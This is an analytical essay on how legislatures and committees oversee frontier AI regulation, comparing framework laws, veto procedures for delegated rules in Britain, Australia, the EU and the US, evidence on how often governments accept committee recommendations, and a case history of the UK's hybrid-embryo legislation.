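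Supporters of committee oversight can reply that having a law nobody can enforce is worse than openly having none, because ministers may stop asking questions if they assume a regulator is handling the matter, and the public may trust a model because it is legally on sale. The staffing figures give this argument some support. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Either figure is small for a team overseeing companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests.

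Even those who want the act enforced accept part of this criticism. The November letter to EU leaders warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for instance by checking how much computing power a developer has used. Until the EU can do this, a company's compliance documents may be little more reliable than the voluntary statements they replaced.

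The Commission does not depend entirely on the companies, however. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. A shortage of staff is easier to fix than a shortage of legal power. The Commission can hire more engineers under the existing act, but a British committee would need new legislation before it could have a model inspected without the developer's consent. On this point the advocates of binding law have the better argument, provided governments pay for the engineers.

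The Commission's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic should provide better evidence than either side has now. If the AI Office uses its powers to find a danger the companies had not disclosed, or makes them change how they contain their agents, critics will find it hard to argue that the law gives only false assurance. If the cases end in long disputes over the research exemption while similar accidents continue, they will have a strong example.

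Comparing Europe with Britain would also help, but it will be difficult because the same developers serve both markets and may adopt one set of safety practices for all their customers. British users could then benefit from the European law, and a British committee might appear to have succeeded without binding law.

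## The case for a framework law whose later rules committees check

Supporters of a framework law want parliament to give a regulator binding powers over frontier developers now. The detailed rules would come later and change as models changed. A standing committee would examine each rule, and parliament could block any it found unacceptable.

### What the act would fix and what it would leave open

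For example, the act could require developers to report serious incidents and could set the maximum fine for failing to do so, while the rules would define which incidents count and how quickly a company must report them. California's legislators put those details in the statute, so they would have to pass another law to count a loss of control that injures nobody as an incident. Under a framework law, a minister could make that change within weeks.

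One important part of the EU's AI Act already works this way. Article 51 lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act, the EU's name for this kind of rule. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the Commission can apply the stricter duties to those models without asking legislators to amend the Act.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology. It also insisted that the government must decide which risks society should accept, and be accountable to parliament for those decisions. These demands are hard to meet together, because the faster ministers can change the rules, the less time parliament has to question them. Supporters of a framework law hope that having a committee check every change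 will satisfy both.

Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence is the closest example of a committee on AI working alongside a statute, the EU AI Act. In December 2025 it made 85 recommendations, including one for a permanent committee on AI.

But the Irish committee can't block a rule that the Commission makes under the AI Act. If the Commission changed the threshold for systemic risk, only the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, could stop it. The Irish committee could at most question its minister about how Ireland intended to vote. Its experience suggests that a committee still has plenty to do once a statute is in place. But we can't learn from it whether a committee would improve the rules if its legislature could veto them, so the better evidence comes from legislatures that can.

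### How a legislature blocks a rule

| Procedure | Who can block a rule | Deadline | Can they amend the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British negative procedure | Either House (only the Commons on financial matters) | Usually 40 days | No |
| British affirmative procedure | Either House, by refusing approval (only the Commons on financial matters) | Before the rule takes effect, or soon afterwards if it is urgent | Almost never |
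| Australian disallowance | Either chamber | 15 sitting days to give notice, then 15 more to decide | No, but a chamber can cancel part of a rule |
| Article 290 of the EU treaty | European Parliament or Council | Set by each law; three months under the AI Act, with a possible three more | No |
| US Congressional Review Act | Both chambers with the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it | 60 days to introduce a resolution, not counting long recesses | No |

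In Britain, the statute that lets ministers make rules usually sets the procedure for parliament to check them. Under the negative procedure, a rule becomes law when the minister signs it and stays in force unless either House votes to annul it. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a motion to annul may never be debated. Under the affirmative procedure, parliament has to vote for the rule. Ministers usually present a draft and wait for the vote, but some statutes let them put an urgent rule into force immediately, and it lapses unless parliament soon approves it. Ministers made many of the coronavirus lockdown rules this way.

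Two permanent committees advise the Houses on these rules, but neither can block one. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which has seven MPs and seven peers and is chaired by an opposition MP, checks the rules' legal quality but does not assess their policy. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* explains that the committee looks for faults such as defective drafting, unjustified delay and doubt about whether the minister had the power to make the rule. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considers policy and can warn the House that a rule may fail to achieve its purpose.

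In Australia, once a member gives notice of a motion to disallow a rule, the chamber has 15 sitting days to deal with the motion. If it is neither withdrawn nor decided in that time, the rule is disallowed automatically, so the government can't keep the rule by avoiding a debate. For six months afterwards, the government can't make a rule that is the same in substance without the chamber's agreement.

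The Australian Senate has had a committee for this work since 1932. It has three government senators, including the chair, and three from outside the government. According to the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the committee checks every legislative instrument against a list of principles. These include whether the minister consulted the people affected, whether the rule gives officials poorly defined powers, and whether it deals with something so important that parliament should have legislated instead. Like its British counterpart, the committee does not consider the merits of the policy. When the Senate's right to cancel a rule is about to expire, the chair can lodge a "protective" notice to preserve it while the committee and the minister continue to correspond.

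In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators authorise the Commission to supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. These changes take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects in time. Either can also revoke the power. A parliamentary committee normally prepares Parliament's objection, but a majority of all members of Parliament must support it, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. In July 2022, an objection to rules that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable received 278 of the 353 votes it needed, with 328 members voting against it.

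The US Congress has less control over regulators, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send their rules to Congress, and most major rules then wait 60 days before taking effect. Congress can overturn a rule with a joint resolution of disapproval, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. Presidents seldom want to cancel their own administration's rules, so Congress has used the act mainly just after the White House changed parties. It overturned 20 rules between 1996 and the end of 2024, and more than a dozen others in 2025.

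Disapproval under the American act also bars the agency from issuing another rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If Congress rejected a badly written rule on testing frontier models, the agency might be unsure whether it could legally issue a better one.

### How often legislatures use these powers

British parliamentarians hardly ever reject a rule. They rejected 17 of about 170,000 statutory instruments (the usual form of delegated legislation in Britain) between 1950 and 2016, or one in 10,000. The Commons last rejected one in 1979, an order on paraffin prices.

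The committees do a lot of work even without a veto. In the parliamentary session of 2024–26, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined 1,324 instruments and drew parliament's attention to 138 of them, about a tenth. The most common grounds were poor legislative practice (52 times) and defective drafting (49 times). In 21 cases the committee doubted whether the minister had the legal power to make the rule. The science department, which was then responsible for AI, produced 33 instruments, and the committee reported two of them.

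The Australian committee examined 1,885 instruments in 2023 and 1,500 in 2024. Its chair lodged 14 protective notices in 2023 and nine in 2024. Ministers and agencies gave 81 undertakings in 2023 and 93 in 2024 to make changes in response to the committee's concerns. They fulfilled 48% of the 2023 undertakings by the end of that year and 70% of the 2024 undertakings by the end of 2024. The improvement followed a change in August 2024, when the committee began publishing a list of undertakings outstanding for more than 90 days.

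The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2025* (2025) lists notices against ten instruments, including some that individual members lodged because they disliked the policy. By late November, neither chamber had disallowed any of the instruments, and three motions had reached a vote and failed. The committee's chair had lodged three of the notices. She had withdrawn two and announced that she would withdraw the third.

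Kenya's Senate rejects rules more often, though still rarely. By 26 May 2026, its clerk had received 144 instruments, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Statutory Instruments Tracker* (2026). Senators had approved 67 and annulled two. Another 11 were void because they arrived late, and 11 more counted as approved without a decision. The responsible authorities had withdrawn or republished 16, and the remaining 37 were still before the committee. More than five times as many rules were void for lateness as were annulled by senators. The authorities may have withdrawn some rules to avoid a defeat, but the totals don't show why.

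A dispute over parking in Canberra shows what Australian committees and ministers bargain about. In 2024 the government issued new parking rules for federal land. The Senate committee had doubts about whether the rules complied with the law, how much discretion they gave officials, how well the government had explained them and how they affected personal rights. On 18 December, the minister promised to amend the explanatory statement, which accompanies a rule and explains what it does and why.

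The chair nevertheless lodged a notice to disallow the rules on 10 February 2025. She announced on 12 February that she intended to withdraw it, and did so the next day. The minister carried out the promise on 18 February, according to an index of undertakings kept by the Parliament of Australia. The minister had made the promise almost two months before the notice, so the notice can't have caused it, although the minister would have known from the start that the committee could lodge one. The notice was more likely meant to keep the veto available until the committee was satisfied. The undertaking changed only the explanation of the rules.

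### Whether a rare veto is a weak one

Vetoes may be rare either because legislators are too deferential to use the power or because officials fear a veto and correct their rules in advance. Some evidence supports the second explanation. British departments routinely send drafts under the affirmative procedure to the joint committee's lawyers before presenting them to parliament. Only one of the 138 instruments the committee reported in 2024–26 was a draft of this kind. After an earlier report on recurring errors, the government also told departments to review how they check their work.

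These corrections concern drafting and legality, and there is less evidence that committees change the substance of a rule. Of the 93 Australian undertakings in 2024, 85 were promises to amend an explanatory statement and only seven to amend or revoke the rule itself. If the threat of disallowance regularly made ministers rethink their policies, we would expect more promises to change or revoke rules. However, ministers may drop a bad idea before they write anything down, and no committee could count those cases.

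A better explanation can still be useful when a rule concerns automated systems. In 2024 the Senate committee questioned a rule that let a computer program decide when people must supply information about arriving ships and aircraft. The committee asked how the program weighed different factors and who would notice its mistakes. After several rounds of letters, the agriculture minister described the criteria, the audits and when an officer could replace the program's decision, and added this to the explanatory statement. The committee now cites that statement as an example of best practice.

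The committee had less success with a rule that appeared to let a program decide whether some visa holders could study critical technologies. The minister replied that the law did not require him to use a program for such decisions. In November 2024 he promised to amend the explanatory statement, but the parliament's index still listed the promise as outstanding in 2025.

Legislatures sometimes change policy by refusing to approve a rule. In October 2015 the House of Lords declined to approve cuts to tax credits, which are payments to people on low incomes, until ministers had planned how to protect those who would lose money. The government abandoned the cuts the next month. In September 2016 the European Parliament voted by 602 to 4 against rules on what sellers of complex investments must tell customers. The Commission revised the rules, and the law they supplemented took effect a year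 later than planned.

Winning the British case also put the Lords' veto at risk. The government commissioned a review, which recommended that the Lords lose the power to reject such rules outright. Ministers did not carry out the recommendation, but an unelected chamber has reason to use its veto sparingly if each use could lead to its removal. A House of Lords committee argued in 2018 that this caution goes too far. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments* reports the committee's view that a defeat over delegated legislation "need not be considered momentous or fatal", because the government can present a corrected version the following day.

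The threat of a veto seems to deter legal mistakes and poor explanations, but it probably does much less to deter bad policy that is lawful and well explained.

### Laws that leave nearly everything to ministers

The strongest objection to framework laws is constitutional. A government can use a short statute to take wide powers and decide what to do with them later, when parliament can no longer amend the proposal. In *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (2026), the Hansard Society, a research body that studies parliament, objected to the use of such powers for online safety. It calls the extreme cases "skeleton" bills, which contain "powers rather than policy".

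Britain's recent treatment of AI chatbots lends the objection some support. In March 2026, ministers added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots by regulation. In Britain, a power to change an act this way is called a Henry VIII power, after the king who ruled partly by proclamation. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explained that the government and the communications regulator had found that the existing act treated chatbots unevenly.

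Critics accepted the aim but disliked the method. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises a network of online safety campaigners, said the government was in effect adding a third to the Online Safety Act. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports that parliament would have only a yes-or-no vote on the new rules. Baroness Kidron, who had her own amendments on chatbots, told the Lords that the government's very broad power was "not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Another peer complained in the same debate that departments often supplied no impact assessment or useful explanation with their regulations.

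In April the minister offered to bring the chatbot regulations to the House, its committees and Kidron personally. Kidron thanked him but replied that the regulations would not extend to enforcement, according to Parallel Parliament. A committee that checks rules afterwards can examine the regulations a minister chooses to write, but it can't add enforcement powers the minister has left out. The bill became law at the end of April, and in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood said it expected ministers to use the new powers.

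Ministers have practical reasons for leaving details until later. Hanson and Levitt defended a different power in the same bill, over offenders convicted of child cruelty, by arguing that the bill's timetable left no time to consult the police fully and that the power would allow this later. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a government may need to consult developers and independent experts before it can write a workable rule. This is a good argument for delegating the details of a policy that parliament has already agreed, but a poor one for delegating the policy itself, since the government could have consulted before it introduced the bill.

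In October the government sought powers over AI developers by a similar route. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tabled on 19 October concerned security incidents involving AI, and delegated legislation and a consultation were to follow. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described the amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests of their models. If an energy company relied on a model, for example, the developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

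Such a power would partly fill the gap that matters most for frontier AI, which is the state's dependence on developers' consent. But the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and Smith expected parliament to have only one real chance to examine it. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of Britain's ten gaps.

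Smith also worries that regulation will slow British access to new models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures predate any use of the proposed power, so they can't show its effect. But developers might reasonably be more cautious about a country where a minister could rewrite their obligations at short notice.

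The original cyber bill would also have let a minister use regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny that parliament required for a code of practice under the bill, and so weaken the check on the minister's own work. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove this power, following advice from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers (House of Lords, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). That committee examines bills before parliament grants the powers in them, when members can still change the wording. For a framework law on AI, this early examination may be more valuable than anything a committee could do later.

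The House of Lords committee that reported in 2018 accepted that parliament must delegate some details, but it objected particularly to ministers using regulations to create criminal offences and public bodies. On that view, an AI act should itself establish the regulator, name the main duties of developers, set the maximum penalties and define which models it might cover. Ministers could adjust technical thresholds, reporting deadlines and the form of safety documents. Such a law would be longer than a skeleton bill but much shorter than the EU AI Act.

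### Whether the checks suit rules for frontier AI

Committees that consider only legality would miss many of the mistakes that matter for frontier AI. Suppose a minister could set how much computing power a developer can use before it must submit a model for testing. If the minister set the threshold ten times too high, the most dangerous models might go untested. The British joint committee would have no reason to object, provided the regulation was clear and the minister had the power to make it.

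Parliament could have a committee that follows AI policy, such as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, review the rules and report on their substance before any vote. The Australian audit committee's proposal for a permanent AI committee would go further, because ministers would need that committee's approval to make the rules. Either arrangement would bring subject knowledge to a process in which lawyers now do much of the work. It would also make disagreements more partisan, because the existing committees can usually agree that a rule is badly drafted, but members of different parties may not agree on how much risk the public should bear.

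Any veto that allows no amendments also gives more influence over time to those who want less regulation, even if parliament as a whole wants more. Members who think a safety rule is too strict can get what they want by voting to block it, but if those who think it is too weak do the same, they may leave developers with no rule at all. The government could present a stronger version the next day, as the Lords committee suggested, but it is not obliged to.

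None of these procedures helps when a minister writes no rules. The power over chatbots, for example, lets the minister decide whether and when to act. A policy committee can complain about the delay, as the Treasury Committee did about unused powers in finance, but the committees that check delegated legislation have nothing to examine. Parliament can reduce this risk by requiring the minister, in the framework law, to make certain rules by a fixed date. It could also write a simple version of each duty into that law, to apply until the detailed rules are ready. Members could then reject a new rule they thought too weak, and the simple duty would still bind developers.

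Urgent rules need a different arrangement. During the passage of the cyber bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting regulations give ministers last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* reproduces the text. A 40-day committee review before such an order took effect would be too slow, but few legislators would want a minister to hold this power without a quick check.

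Britain has a model for this in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers serious national emergencies. Ministers can put emergency regulations into force at once, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Unusually, the two Houses can also agree to amend them. A framework law could apply the same terms to an order that halts a frontier model. The regulator could then act within hours, and parliament could narrow the order within a week instead of having to either accept all of it or let the model run again.

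## How often governments act on committee recommendations

A committee without veto power depends on ministers to act on its advice. Researchers have tried to measure how often ministers do so, mainly by counting the recommendations that governments accept. By that measure, requests for large changes usually fail. But the measure has serious faults, some of which make committees look less influential than they are.

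### The British count

The fullest British evidence comes from a 2011 study by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London. It covered seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010, none of them a science committee. Labour governed throughout the period, and the whole House did not yet elect committee chairs.

According to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the project, Commons select committees probably produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in those years, with about 19,000 recommendations aimed at central government. Russell and Benton worked with committee staff to analyse 216 reports. They classed recommendations by the size of the policy change requested and by how far the government accepted them, and looked at what the government then did. They also held more than 50 interviews with people in parliament and government,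 which could reveal influence the documents did not record.

Governments fully accepted 12% of the recommendations and partly or implicitly accepted another 28%, as Brennan notes in *Analysing Government Responses to Committee Reports*. They fully rejected 5% and partly or implicitly rejected 28%. They neither accepted nor rejected another 25%.

People usually sum up these results by saying that governments accept about 40% of recommendations and implement a similar share. Most of that 40% is partial or implied acceptance, so a government may have accepted only the easier part of a proposal. The accepted and implemented recommendations may also differ, since a government can drop a promise or later adopt an idea it first rejected.

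Governments were less likely to accept requests for larger changes. About 40% of recommendations asked for a small change or for an existing policy to continue. Governments at least partly accepted 34% of requests for medium changes and 14% of requests for large ones. The Nuffield Foundation's summary gives a success rate of around a third for "significant" changes, which fits these figures only if medium requests greatly outnumbered large ones. The 14% figure is therefore more relevant to proposals for a new law on frontier AI, which would be a large change.

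The government acted on requests to disclose information more often than on other kinds of recommendations. This is probably because publishing a document is usually easier than changing a policy, and a minister who refuses may appear to be hiding something.

Russell and Benton concluded that committees have considerable influence, because even a modest success rate produces many changes. They estimated that governments accept more than 200 medium or large recommendations a year. That total is useful for judging the whole committee system, but a committee that needs one particular change has to consider the odds of getting it.

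Suppose a committee recommends two legal powers, one to test AI models without the developer's consent and one to halt a deployment. If each is a large change with a 14% chance of at least partial acceptance, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted, even in part, is about 26% (1 − 0.86 × 0.86). The chance for both is about 2%.

The decisions on the two powers would probably not be independent. A minister who opposes legislation would refuse both, while one who has decided to legislate might put both in the same bill. If the two requests always succeeded or failed together, the chance of getting both would rise to 14%, and the chance of getting at least one would fall to the same figure. A committee that needs several powers to work together therefore has good reason to present them as a package.

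### Australian results and the problem of late replies

Monk's *Committee Inquiries in the Australian Parliament and their Influence on Government* examined 100 reports from the federal parliament of 2001 to 2004. On average, the committee's majority made 11 recommendations per report, and the government accepted three of them (27%). It accepted almost none of the recommendations from dissenting members.

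Another study of reports from those years, *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports*, found that 60% of the reports seeking new action had at least one recommendation accepted. If each report had 11 recommendations, each with an independent 27% chance of acceptance, the figure would be about 97%. Part of the gap may arise because the samples differ and some reports contain few recommendations. But the gap also suggests that governments take up some reports and ignore others entirely. If British governments do the same, the realistic chance in the example above is below 26%.

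The statistical analysis also linked success to the type of committee and inquiry, agreement between the parties, and press coverage. The link with party agreement doesn't prove that unanimity persuades ministers, because members of different parties may find it easier to agree on modest proposals, which governments also find easier to accept.

Brennan compared standing committees in two Australian lower houses for a course assignment on parliamentary practice. The sample was small, with 22 reports from the federal House of Representatives and 16 from the New South Wales Legislative Assembly, but the difference between them was large.

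| Committees and period | Reports | Recommendations accepted | Reports without a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| British House of Commons, 1997–2010 | 216 | 12% fully, 28% partly or implicitly | Not given |
| Australian federal parliament, 2001–04 | 100 | 27% | 32% |
| Australian House of Representatives, 2013–16 | 22 | 13% fully, 2% partly | 41% |
| New South Wales Legislative Assembly, 2011–15 | 16 | 45% fully, 8% partly | None |

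The two lowest rows leave out recommendations that governments accepted "in principle", which can commit a minister to very little. Including them would raise the total to 23% for the House of Representatives and 74% for New South Wales. The British study might have counted some of those replies as implicit acceptance, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Brennan could not tell why New South Wales did much better. Its committees may have asked for less, or its ministers may have taken them more seriously. The formal deadline doesn't explain the difference, because both governments were supposed to reply within six months. The New South Wales government took 196 days on average, while the federal government took 676 days when it replied.

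Brennan also used the Speaker's lists of overdue replies. In each year from 2008 to 2017, more than half of the listed reports whose deadline had passed still had no government reply. These lists make the record look somewhat worse than it was, because an unanswered report stays on the list every year, while an answered one appears only if the reply came in the previous six months. The 22 reports are a fairer test. Nine of them still had no reply when Brennan checked, more than a year after that parliament had ended.

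Australian governments have long been slow to answer committee reports. The Senate set its three-month target for responses in March 1973 (Gill, 2023). A later House of Representatives committee found that the government had answered only one of 68 reports on time in the parliament sitting in 1997, according to the Parliament of Australia. In March 2026, the Australian MP Kate Chaney counted more than 50 House committee inquiries that the government had failed to answer since its election in 2022 (*Government is ignoring parliament's best work*, 2026).

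The long wait for a reply to the Senate's AI inquiry was therefore fairly normal for Australia. Brennan points out that delay does the most harm in fast-changing fields, because the recommendations may be out of date by the time a minister accepts them.

### From acceptance to action

A government may accept a recommendation promptly and still not carry it out. In 2015 an Australian committee on tax found that the Treasury had stopped carrying out a recommendation it had formally accepted. The Treasury had not told the auditors or the audit committee, and the change came to light only because the tax committee held a follow-up inquiry. The tax committee accepted that circumstances can change, but said the Treasury should have explained its decision.

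The British government reports more openly on recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending and has a reputation as parliament's most influential oversight committee. Since 2012 the government has published regular progress reports on what it has done about them. *Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2023) tracked all 615 recommendations from 2010 to 2012 through the first 14 of these reports.

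The study found plenty of detail about individual recommendations, but little about whether departments had carried them out on time or well. Departments also had enough freedom in their reporting to game the system. For instance, a department could call a recommendation complete after publishing a plan, even if the committee had wanted the problem fixed. This committee is one of the best documented in Britain, so outsiders probably know even less about what happens to most other committees' recommendations.

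*Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (Peckham, Dacre and colleagues, 2022) describes a panel of independent experts that the Commons Health and Social Care Committee created to assess how well the government was meeting its own commitments. A similar panel on AI could track promises such as the one to consult on a frontier AI law.

Governments do not always act when a committee persists. After a woman died on a cruise ship in 2002, an Australian House committee investigated crimes at sea and made 11 recommendations in June 2013. The government replied 16 months later. It agreed to two recommendations, agreed to four in principle, noted two and rejected three. The committee was so dissatisfied that it opened another inquiry to examine the reply.

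One rejected idea was a law requiring cruise companies to give passengers certain information. Ministers preferred a voluntary agreement with the companies. The committee gave way but asked the government to report on the agreement's progress by the end of 2015. The government's second reply arrived in September 2016, about 15 months after the committee's second report. It kept the same position and did not promise to report back on the agreement. The committee had given up its request for a binding duty and had no assurance that it would learn whether the voluntary agreement worked. AI committees could easily end up in the same position.

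### Acceptance that proves little

A high acceptance rate can make a committee look more influential than it is. Members may recommend something officials already plan to do, either because they don't know about the plan or because they want to encourage it. When a committee asks a government to continue an existing policy, the government can accept without doing anything new.

Committees can also raise their success rate by asking for less. Caygill (2019), in *A critical analysis of post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament*, studied inquiries into how well existing laws were working. Whether governments accepted a recommendation was strongly related to how demanding it was, and Caygill argues that committees deliberately made weaker recommendations so that more would be accepted. The pattern alone doesn't prove that this was deliberate, because members may sincerely prefer modest reforms.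 But if Caygill is right, judging committees by how many recommendations are accepted encourages them to make weak ones. For example, a committee could improve its score by recommending better guidance on frontier AI when it believes that only a legal duty would work.

Committees have a reasonable case for making modest requests. A former British minister said that he took their proposals more seriously than those from other sources because a committee had already applied a political filter. Ministers may listen because committee members have dropped the ideas that no government would adopt. However, this filtering is a problem when it removes an unpopular idea that would reduce the risk.

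### Influence that leaves no record

Counting formal replies can also make a committee look less effective than it was. In September 2014, a temporary Australian committee published *Pivot North*, a report on developing the north of the country. In June 2015, the government announced funding for several of the measures the committee had recommended, but it did not formally reply until October 2017. Anyone who checked for replies in 2016 would have counted the report as ignored, although the government had apparently acted on it within nine months. Brennan regards this case as an exception.

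Committees also influence bills without getting credit in a formal reply. *The Role of Select Committees*, a chapter on lawmaking at Westminster, finds that committees had extensive influence on the 12 bills it examines in detail. They helped set the agenda, informed other members and encouraged amendments. But these bills had all reached parliament, and a committee on frontier AI may find it much harder to persuade ministers to introduce a bill.

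Benton considered deterrence the most important kind of influence. She explained in the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* that people inside government often ask themselves how a decision would look to a committee. This is a case of anticipated reactions, in which an official about to approve a weak policy imagines having to defend it at a public hearing and changes it. The committee never learns of the weaker version, so it makes no recommendation that researchers could count as a success.

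The evidence for this effect comes mainly from interviews. Officials are well placed to know what worried them, but they can't say reliably how often the worry changed a decision, or by how much. Some may have kept the same policy and written a better defence of it. The effect is probably real, but nobody knows its size, so supporters of committees can't add it to the 40%.

Deterrence should work better when officials expect to be questioned. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* reached a similar conclusion from more than 40 interviews and from case studies of the Defence Committee, the Home Affairs Committee and a parliamentary commission on banking standards. It advised committees to recognise the value of predictable scrutiny and "pester power", and to rely more on expertise and relationships than on their formal status. This favours a standing committee over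 a temporary one, because officials have little reason to fear a committee that will soon disband.

### Who deserves the credit

Researchers can rarely credit a committee with a policy change because they can rarely know what the government would have done without it. Benton described the Health Committee's intervention in the 2005 debate on banning smoking as a possible tipping point, but many other groups were also pressing for a ban. The committee's report may have changed the outcome or only brought forward a decision that MPs would have made anyway. The Treasury Committee's work on AI in finance raises the same difficulty, since the Bank of England had begun its own work on AI years earlier.

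Researchers have tried to address this problem by combining several kinds of evidence. In *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK*, Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon noted that claims about ministers routinely following committee advice rested largely on anecdotes. They studied one education committee from 1997 to 2005 using indirect measures and interviews. This is better than relying on hand-picked examples, but an interview still records what someone believes caused a decision.

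Neither committees nor governments have much incentive to find out more about this. The Institute for Government found committees "remarkably uninterested" in feedback on their work, and governments gain little from evaluations that credit parliament with improvements. The Institute also observed that some committees had clearly become more prominent between 2010 and 2015, but it was unclear whether their impact had grown. The British acceptance figures mostly predate that change, so acceptance rates may be higher or lower today.

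### What the odds mean for frontier AI

Most of the changes the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants for frontier AI would count as large. Legal access to models, a power to stop a deployment and a duty on developers to prevent harm would all need legislation, and the companies that would have to comply are powerful. The 14% figure is a sensible starting point for judging the chances of such requests, though it is not a forecast. British ministers earlier showed interest in a frontier AI law, which may improve the odds a little, but they did not follow through.

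Partial acceptance of a recommendation on AI could achieve very little. Suppose a committee asks for compulsory testing so that developers cannot refuse it, and the government offers a new voluntary agreement instead. A researcher might reasonably record this as a partial success, but developers could still refuse the tests.

A standing committee can at least ask again. If it made the same large request five times, each with an independent 14% chance of success, it would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance would usually be lower because the same ministers would have the same objections each time. The chance could rise sharply after an election or a serious accident, and a committee that already had evidence and a detailed proposal would be well placed to use the opportunity.

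Governments are more likely to act on a committee's smaller requests, such as publishing more of what they know about AI models, explaining why they have not used a power, or correcting a badly designed rule. This suits the role that supporters of a framework law have in mind for committees. Committee persuasion is a less reliable way to get the legal powers themselves created, which should also worry those who want binding law first if they are counting on a committee report to bring it about.

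When the government replies to the business committee's November report, the number of recommendations it accepts will be less informative than whether it commits to a bill, what powers the bill would contain and when ministers would introduce it.

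## What committees changed in four fast-moving fields

Case histories can sometimes show why a government changed its mind, because ministers and committees leave dated documents and researchers can interview the people involved. Counts of accepted recommendations can't show this. Embryo research, nuclear waste, facial recognition and online harms resemble AI closely enough to be useful cases. In each, science or technology raised questions that the law had not settled, and a committee pressed the government to act differently. Few people study the inquiries that changed nothing, so these cases are not a fair sample of committee work and are better evidence of how committees succeed than of how often they do.

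### Hybrid embryos in Britain

In November 2006, researchers in London and Newcastle asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, Britain's fertility regulator, for permission to put human genetic material into animal eggs. They would first remove most of the eggs' own genetic material. They wanted stem cells for studying disease, and human eggs were scarce. The regulator licensed embryo research under a 1990 act, but lawyers and scientists disagreed about whether the act covered the resulting embryos.

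A month later the government published a White Paper (a document setting out planned legislation) that proposed to ban the creation of embryos combining human and animal material, but to let ministers allow some of them later by regulation. The Department of Health admitted that it had no view on whether or when ministers would do so.

In its *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*, published on 5 April 2007, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that ministers and scientists meant different things by "hybrid" and "chimera". On a broad reading, the government's proposed ban might have covered laboratory animals carrying human disease genes, and researchers had already created more than 20,000 strains of such mice and rats. The public health minister, Caroline Flint, listed precisely what she meant only after the committee had questioned her. The committee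 doubted that the government had understood its own proposal.

The committee also took legal advice and designed an alternative. The law would start with a general prohibition, but the regulator could license anything that parliament had not specifically ruled out. Parliament would rule out only keeping an embryo for more than 14 days and placing one in a woman. If a new technique alarmed ministers, they could halt it for a limited period while they decided whether to propose a ban, which both Houses would have to approve. The government's plan, by contrast, would have made new research wait until a minister allowed it.

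Ministers gave way in two stages. Their draft bill of May 2007 allowed most of these embryos under licence but still banned those made by mixing human and animal eggs and sperm. A temporary joint committee of nine MPs and nine peers then examined the draft. It heard 46 witnesses and reported within 11 weeks, according to White (2008), in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill [HL]*, a briefing for MPs. The joint committee wanted parliament to set a broad definition and let the regulator apply it, because a list of permitted types would soon be outdated. In October the government promised to permit research on all types.

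The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* became law that November. It prohibits creating or keeping a "human admixed embryo" without a licence, placing one in a woman, or keeping one beyond 14 days. The science committee had proposed a similar scheme 19 months earlier, although the last two restrictions already existed in some form in the 1990 act.

In *The ‘Powerless Parliament’?* (2015), Mark Goodwin and Stephen Bates examined how much of this the committees caused. They interviewed 26 current or former members of parliament and two scientific advisers, and compared the committees' reports with successive versions of the law. They conclude that the two committees made the government reverse its position on hybrid embryos. They also credit the joint committee with stopping a plan to merge the fertility regulator with the body that oversees human tissue. One member boasted that the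 joint committee "sank below the waterline, about a third of the government legislation".

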